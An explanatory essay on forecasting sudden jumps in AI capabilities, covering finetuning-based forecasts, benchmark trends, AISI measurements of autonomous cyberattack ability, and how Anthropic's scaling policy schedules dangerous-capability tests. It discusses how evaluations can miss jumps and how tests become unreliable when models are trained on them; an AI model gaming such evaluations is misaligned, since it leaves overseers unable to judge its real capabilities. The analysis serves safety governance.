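When every existing model scores at chance on a task, forecasters have no upward trend to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) finetuned small models (trained them further on examples of the task) to look for signs of a coming jump. They found that finetuned models began to improve at a higher loss than models given only a few examples in a prompt, so the jump appeared in weaker models. Finetuning on more examples shifted it to even weaker models.

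They used this pattern to work backwards. They finetuned each small model on different numbers of examples and found the loss at which scores began to rise for each number. They then fitted a formula for how that loss depends on the number of examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

E is the loss at which improvement begins, and k, α and C are constants. To forecast the jump without finetuning, they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

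Suppose improvement begins at a loss of 2.2 after finetuning on 10,000 examples and at 2.1 after 1,000. If α is 1, each tenfold reduction in examples lowers the starting point by 0.1. With ten examples in a prompt, the jump should begin at a loss of 1.9, even if no existing model has a loss that low.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a series of models with public copies saved during training. They fitted the formula to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU, the math word problems of GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the loss at which improvement began.

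The researchers then removed the strongest of the small models to see how early the method would have worked. It could forecast the jump from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. They contrast this with OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation on HumanEval, where small models had already begun to succeed. A forecast made with a quarter of the compute could help a developer that scales up in small steps, but not one that moves straight to a model ten times as large.

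Snell and colleagues already knew when the larger models had improved. They also compared several formulas on the same four benchmarks, so the chosen formula may have larger errors on a new task than the ones they reported.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast whose outcome nobody knew, using APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. The researchers predicted that improvement would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they could not check this without a larger model trained on the same data.

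The APPS forecast also shows that an allowance of 0.1 can be generous. The predicted starting point was only about 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, but reaching it would take more than four times as many parameters. An error of 0.1 in loss at that scale could therefore make the forecast of model size wrong by a large factor.

### Forecasts by people

Human forecasters have usually addressed the broader question of how well the best model will do by a certain date. MMLU was one of the two tests in the competition that Bowman cited, where models passed the forecasts for 2024 within a year. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. One outside forecaster had estimated GPT-4's loss and used it to predict an MMLU score of 79.4%, about seven points too low.

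Forecasts have continued to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it writes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This judgement is provisional because many of the survey's questions are about future dates.

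As in the earlier competition, people may have misjudged spending, new methods or the effects of scale, and these errors don't show which. Still, the errors show that uncertainty about a forecast is not a reason to expect slow progress. Forecasts can also err in the other direction, as OpenAI's prediction for the easiest HumanEval problems was too high.

### A steady index and abrupt benchmarks

Progress looks more regular when researchers combine many tests. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index, which puts models on a common scale. The following scores come from its undated analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra:

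| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on the index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Extending that rate from GPT-5 gives about 166 for September 2026, one point below GPT-6 Astra's score. But the same analysis found that progress had been about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Extending the earlier rate from GPT-4 would have missed this acceleration and given only about 153 for the same month.

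Scores on individual benchmarks have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives a best score of 0.50% for the models available around the benchmark's release. The foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and, using its standard testing software, 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

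Benchmark designers look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new benchmark often start near zero. An index that combines tests at different stages can rise smoothly even though each test has a period when its scores rise steeply, much as the average loss can fall smoothly while one ability changes quickly. A forecaster who knew the index would still have struggled to predict when ARC-AGI-3 scores would rise sharply.

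Both are trends over time, whereas the 2022 curves compared models of different sizes within one family. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra came from different companies, and successive models can differ in data, design and training methods as well as size. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore evidence that new models' scores on a benchmark can increase greatly within months, but not that scale alone produced a jump.

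### Training and reasoning after pretraining

Most of these forecasting methods concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict general text. Ignoring later training was reasonable for some tests in 2023. For example, OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after further training on human feedback and found that the two versions did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions.

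Developers have since made much greater use of reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. A model attempts problems and receives a reward when its answer passes a check, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This can raise scores without making the model larger, and it optimizes for reward instead of lower loss on general text. Two models with the same pretraining loss may therefore end up with very different abilities. Snell and colleagues had already warned that their formulas might not carry over to models trained in other ways.

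A forecast must also account for how much computation a model will use when it answers. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a programming problem in one attempt, and a user can check automatically whether a program works. With 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The training is identical in both cases, so a forecast based on training compute alone cannot be right for both. Gema and colleagues also found that longer reasoning can lower accuracy.

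Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that these methods weaken the connection between pretraining compute and ability on which many AI rules rely. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Caputo doubted that this wording captures gains from reasoning at the time of use. He also suggested that pretraining was reaching its limits because suitable text was running out, though this claim rested partly on press reports and he acknowledged that others disagreed. His argument about reasoning doesn't depend on that claim, because extra computation in use can improve a model's performance whether or not further pretraining does.

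Some of these gains are predictable. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to forecast how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger ones on GSM8K. They did the same for self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several attempts at a problem. Their forecasts with five attempts per problem were fairly accurate. But they could test these methods on weaker models, which is impossible for a method that nobody has invented yet.

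The software around a model can matter just as much. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software. On the same day, the ARC Prize Foundation also tested it with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model, and it scored 99.9%. Even someone who had perfectly forecast the model's training could not have predicted its score without knowing which software the testers would use.

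## Do jumps on benchmarks justify distrust of forecasts about dangerous capabilities?

Most of the forecasts that researchers have checked so far concerned harmless skills, such as programming and exam questions. The governance papers of 2023 were about cyberattacks, weapons and deception, and they used jumps on harmless tests to cast doubt on forecasts of these. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Scores on some tasks jumped as models grew.
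2. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have missed the jumps.
3. Dangerous capabilities may appear in the same way.
4. Therefore, a forecast made before training cannot by itself show that a planned model will be safe.

A developer should therefore not start a large training run merely because its small models fail a test of a dangerous skill such as hacking. But it can still act on a forecast of danger. If small models can already break into simple systems and get better at it with size, jumps in other skills are no reason to expect a larger model to be harmless.

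The argument's premise is only that dangerous capabilities "may" appear suddenly. This is enough for its conclusion, because no one can use a forecast to prove that a model will be safe while a jump remains a realistic possibility. But anyone deciding how much weight to give a forecast also needs to know how often jumps happen.

### Hindsight in the 2022 evidence

Scores did jump on all-or-nothing metrics, and those metrics are relevant to dangerous capabilities because an attacker needs the whole attack to work. The dispute about metrics matters more for the claim that extrapolation would have missed the jumps, because a forecaster who had tracked the gradual improvement on metrics that give partial credit might have predicted them.

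The evidence for that claim is almost entirely retrospective, since neither Ganguli and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues compared the scores with earlier forecasts. The forecaster who "would have missed" the jumps is therefore hypothetical, and is assumed to expect a flat curve to stay flat. Looking only at curves that later rose shows that such a forecaster would sometimes have been wrong, but not how often.

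The hand labels allow a rough estimate of how often a forecast of continued failure would have been wrong. Before PaLM, no model had beaten chance on 87 of the 210 BIG-bench tasks. PaLM models then beat chance on 42 of these, so a forecast of continued failure on all 87 would have been wrong for 48% of them. This estimate includes the 45 tasks on which PaLM models also failed, so it avoids the problem of picking only the jumps. It is still rough because the labellers had already seen PaLM's results, and PaLM differed from earlier models in its training data as well as its size.

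Forecasters might do better to use the same count to predict that a much larger model will succeed on some of the tests that every earlier model failed, without saying which. An insurer can similarly expect a certain number of fires without knowing which houses will burn. A developer whose models score zero on ten tests of dangerous capabilities would then have a reason to prepare for a much larger model to succeed on a few of them.

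Some recorded forecasts were wrong, including those for MMLU, and Anderljung and colleagues conclude that it is prudent to expect capabilities to advance much faster than many people think. But the forecasts that failed were of the best score by a certain date, not extrapolations from small models to a larger one.

### From short tasks to whole attacks

A harmless skill won't necessarily improve along a different curve from a dangerous one. A model needs much the same ability to find a flaw in a program whether it is helping the owner repair the flaw or a criminal exploit it.

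A better reason to doubt the comparison between benchmark tasks and dangerous capabilities is that a three-digit addition takes a few tokens, while a serious attack takes many actions and several kinds of skill. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine multiple dangerous capabilities. They also point out that extreme harm is difficult to cause, and that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail.

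Needing many skills at once could make a dangerous capability appear more abruptly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on a simulated attack against a company network that takes 32 steps, as described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, the arithmetic is the same as for an exact-match answer of 32 tokens, but an evaluator can also count the steps completed:

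| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Evaluators who recorded only complete attacks would see almost no successes until the model was at least 90% reliable at each step, and then a steep rise. Counting completed steps would reveal progress earlier, because the average would climb from 4 to 15 while four out of five attacks still failed. A long task can therefore give more warning than a short one if evaluators measure its parts. AISI does this by plotting the average number of steps each model completes.

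The steps in a real task vary in difficulty. If one is much harder than the rest, models of very different ability may all stop there. The average number of steps completed would then stay flat until a model got past that step, and might rise abruptly afterwards.

A user, a hired worker or another AI system can also sometimes supply a skill that a model lacks, as Shevlane and colleagues note. A model that fails at one step out of 32 never completes the attack alone, but it could be very useful to someone who can do that step. A test of the unaided model would then reveal the danger too late. Tests of separate parts can instead overstate the danger, because a model may manage every part but lose track of the plan when it has to combine them.

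In biology, for example, models' knowledge and their ability to help in a laboratory can improve at different times. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. AISI reports that the best models have far surpassed these experts in biology and are quickly catching up in chemistry. But it considers knowledge alone far from enough to match the laboratory help that a PhD researcher can give, so it separately tests whether models can write protocols and solve problems in experiments. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AI systems are also helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. The question tests gave an early sign of progress, but a forecaster could not have used them alone to predict when models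 would become useful in a laboratory.

### Choosing what to track

People who distrust forecasts can fairly reply that gradual progress gives a warning only if someone chose a smooth measure and recorded it while models were still failing. Schaeffer and colleagues found a smoother way to score GPT-3's arithmetic almost three years after the model appeared, too late to warn anyone. Anderljung and colleagues saw the choice of measure as an obstacle for forecasters, and it is no easier for dangerous capabilities. For an attack, forecasters could count completed steps, the time an expert would need, or the probability that the model gives to a correct command, and each might lead to a different forecast date.

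Those who trust forecasts more can answer that dangerous capabilities are easier to track than the skills in BIG-bench. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, while the benchmark has more than 200 tasks, so specialists can track several measures for each capability rather than rely on one. This answer is convincing for well-known dangers such as hacking, but it doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought to measure. It also assumes that measures that have risen steadily will keep doing so.

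### Measured trends in cyber capability

AISI's cyber tests provide some evidence about that assumption. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, and AISI estimates how long a human expert would take. From the model's successes and failures, AISI calculates a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes when AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task.

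In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, a pace that the UK government also announced for some cyber tasks. By February 2026, AISI had reduced its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. The difference grows quickly:

| Doubling time | Horizon now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 minutes | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours |
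| 4.7 months | 16 minutes | 94 minutes | 9.2 hours |

Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. Leaving out any one of the earlier models puts the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend didn't depend on a single unusual result. It still underestimated these two models.

It is unclear how far the two models exceeded the trend. AISI's longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, so the tests were too easy to establish an upper limit on what the models could do. AISI also relied on experts' estimates for many completion times instead of timing people. It says it doesn't know whether the two results are an isolated break from the trend or part of a faster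 one.

Other measurements also show fast progress. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research with ten professional security experts. The firm found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but only 5.7 months since 2024, so a line fitted to the whole period would understate the recent rate of progress. For software tasks, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from measurements by METR, a research non-profit.

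These results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that give precise dates. However, the time horizon had been rising for more than a year before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so cyber ability did not jump from nothing to a dangerous level. Anyone who followed the trend knew that models would soon manage longer tasks and was wrong mainly about how soon. That is a less serious error than seeing only scores of zero and concluding that the next model would be safe.

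AISI's results, like the scores on ARC-AGI-3, show a trend over time across different companies' models, so the comparison with the jumps of 2022 is also indirect. A developer extrapolating from its own smaller models would have had different information and might have made a better or worse forecast. AISI calls its curve an imperfect model and does not offer it as a prediction.

AISI also found that a model's abilities could change noticeably between versions with the same name. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received after its first tests, completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. With so few attempts, a gradual rise can look like a new ability, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has about a one-in-three chance of failing all ten. Both simulations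 had no active defenders and began after the attacker had gained entry, so success doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

### What a fourfold test interval can miss

If a forecast can't show that a planned model will be safe, the developer has to test the model while training it. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including partway through a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from further training and better tools.

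The GPT-3 models show how much a fourfold interval can miss. Suppose that OpenAI had tested the 13-billion-parameter model, then trained the 175-billion-parameter model and tested it whenever training compute reached another multiple of four:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10²² | Test of the finished 13-billion-parameter model |
| 9.2 × 10²² | Test during training of the 175-billion-parameter model |
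| 3.1 × 10²³ | End of training for the 175-billion-parameter model |
| 3.7 × 10²³ | Next test due |

Only one test would have fallen between the two finished models, which scored 8% and 80% on three-digit addition. If accuracy had risen evenly with the logarithm of compute, the score on that test would have been about 47%. If most of the rise had come late in training, the score might have been barely above 8%. Testing at every doubling of compute would have added two tests, at about 4.6 × 10²² and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

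The intermediate test would also have been hard to interpret, because at 9.2 × 10²² FLOP the larger model would have been less than a third of the way through its training. Anthropic warned that a partly trained model may do worse because it has not had all its later training, or because performance may not rise evenly with compute during a run. It therefore planned to finetune such models before testing them.

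Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute that a model would have needed without any improvements in training methods, rather than the raw number of operations, and suggested estimating it from measures such as loss. Loss, which researchers could predict well, thus determined when they would look for abilities they could not predict well. This is sensible, but further training can improve a model's reasoning without a similar change in its loss on general text. The three-month rule partly covered such cases.

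Anthropic also added a safety buffer. It designed the tests to give a warning below the level of capability it was worried about, aiming for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the two levels. In the worst case, a model just misses the warning level at one test, and its effective compute has grown fourfold by the next. Effective compute could then grow by another factor of about 1.5 before the model reached the dangerous level, while the evaluators finish their work.

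The buffer works only if the warning appears early enough. GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 12% to 56% between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, with less than twice the compute. If Anthropic had set the warning level at 20% and the dangerous level at 50% on such a benchmark, a model could have passed both between two scheduled evaluations. Testing an easier part of the task might have given an earlier warning, but choosing that part involves the same difficulty as forecasting, because someone has to know which early sign will come before the danger and by how much.

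Anthropic also planned for this failure. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would immediately restrict access to its parameters and consider deleting them. If a released model proved more capable than its tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers. Anthropic also committed to forecast a model's capabilities before each training run, including the likelihood that the model would need stricter safeguards. These forecasts would inform executives and the board but not bind the company. This is close to what the four-step argument supports, since Anthropic used forecasts in planning without relying on them to establish safety.

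### What replaced the fourfold rule

Anthropic later moved away from a schedule based on compute. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. If it determines that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

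Reports on a fixed schedule can come more often than reports after every fourfold increase. Anthropic illustrates one of its definitions with progress equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute each year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so even a six-month schedule is slightly more frequent. However, a developer may use several times as much compute in one training run as in the last. Because the required reports cover models already in use, the schedule doesn't guarantee a test partway through such a run, although Anthropic could still run one.

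The rule for "significantly more capable" models is based on capability itself, which helps when compute is a poor predictor of capability. But the company has to evaluate a model to judge whether the rule applies, so it could miss a jump in an ability that nobody tested. A rule based on a fixed multiple of compute is cruder but leaves less to the company's judgement.

Anthropic says it restructured its policy mainly because no single developer can control the risk from the whole industry. The change is therefore weak evidence about whether the company had become less worried about jumps.

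### More frequent tests and longer lists

The jumps led people both to recommend more tests and to doubt that any fixed list of tests would be enough. These positions are compatible because a success on a test is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model completes a cyberattack, it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used a poor prompt or too few attempts. The model may also succeed after a little more training.

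Repeated testing can catch a sharp change in a known ability, but only if a suitable test already exists.

A fixed list of abilities to test may leave out the one that matters. The 2022 curves provide little evidence about untested abilities, but they show that small models can be a poor guide to what belongs on the list. In 2021, a developer might have dropped a test because every model scored at chance, just before a larger model began to succeed. It is also difficult to imagine every route to harm. Shevlane and colleagues call this the problem of "unknown threat models" and expect it to get worse as models find creative strategies of their own.

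Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, make a similar point by comparing AI with medicines. Drug regulators can require a fairly stable set of tests because they know most of what could go wrong. For example, they know to look for liver damage and how to measure it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the harms from advanced AI are much more ambiguous, so an approval system modelled on drug regulation would fit poorly without better tests and experience with other forms of regulation. The comparison weakens the case for treating a completed set of tests as proof of safety, though the tests are still worth running.

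In 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models at fixed intervals, while acknowledging that its tests were probably not comprehensive and that nobody could establish a true upper limit on a model's capabilities. By 2026, it was no longer willing to specify in detail beforehand which evaluations would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and asked instead for a strong overall argument that the risk was low. This makes it easier to add a newly discovered danger to the assessment, but harder for outsiders to check whether the company has applied the same standard to each model.

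Even tests that cover the right abilities can become too easy. Within about six months of AISI's estimate of an eight-month doubling time, its cyber tasks could no longer be used to measure the limits of the best models, and the institute began building harder simulations with active defences. Developers can also make a test unreliable by training models to pass it, either deliberately or because the questions have leaked into the training data. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some tests private and limiting their overlap with training tasks.
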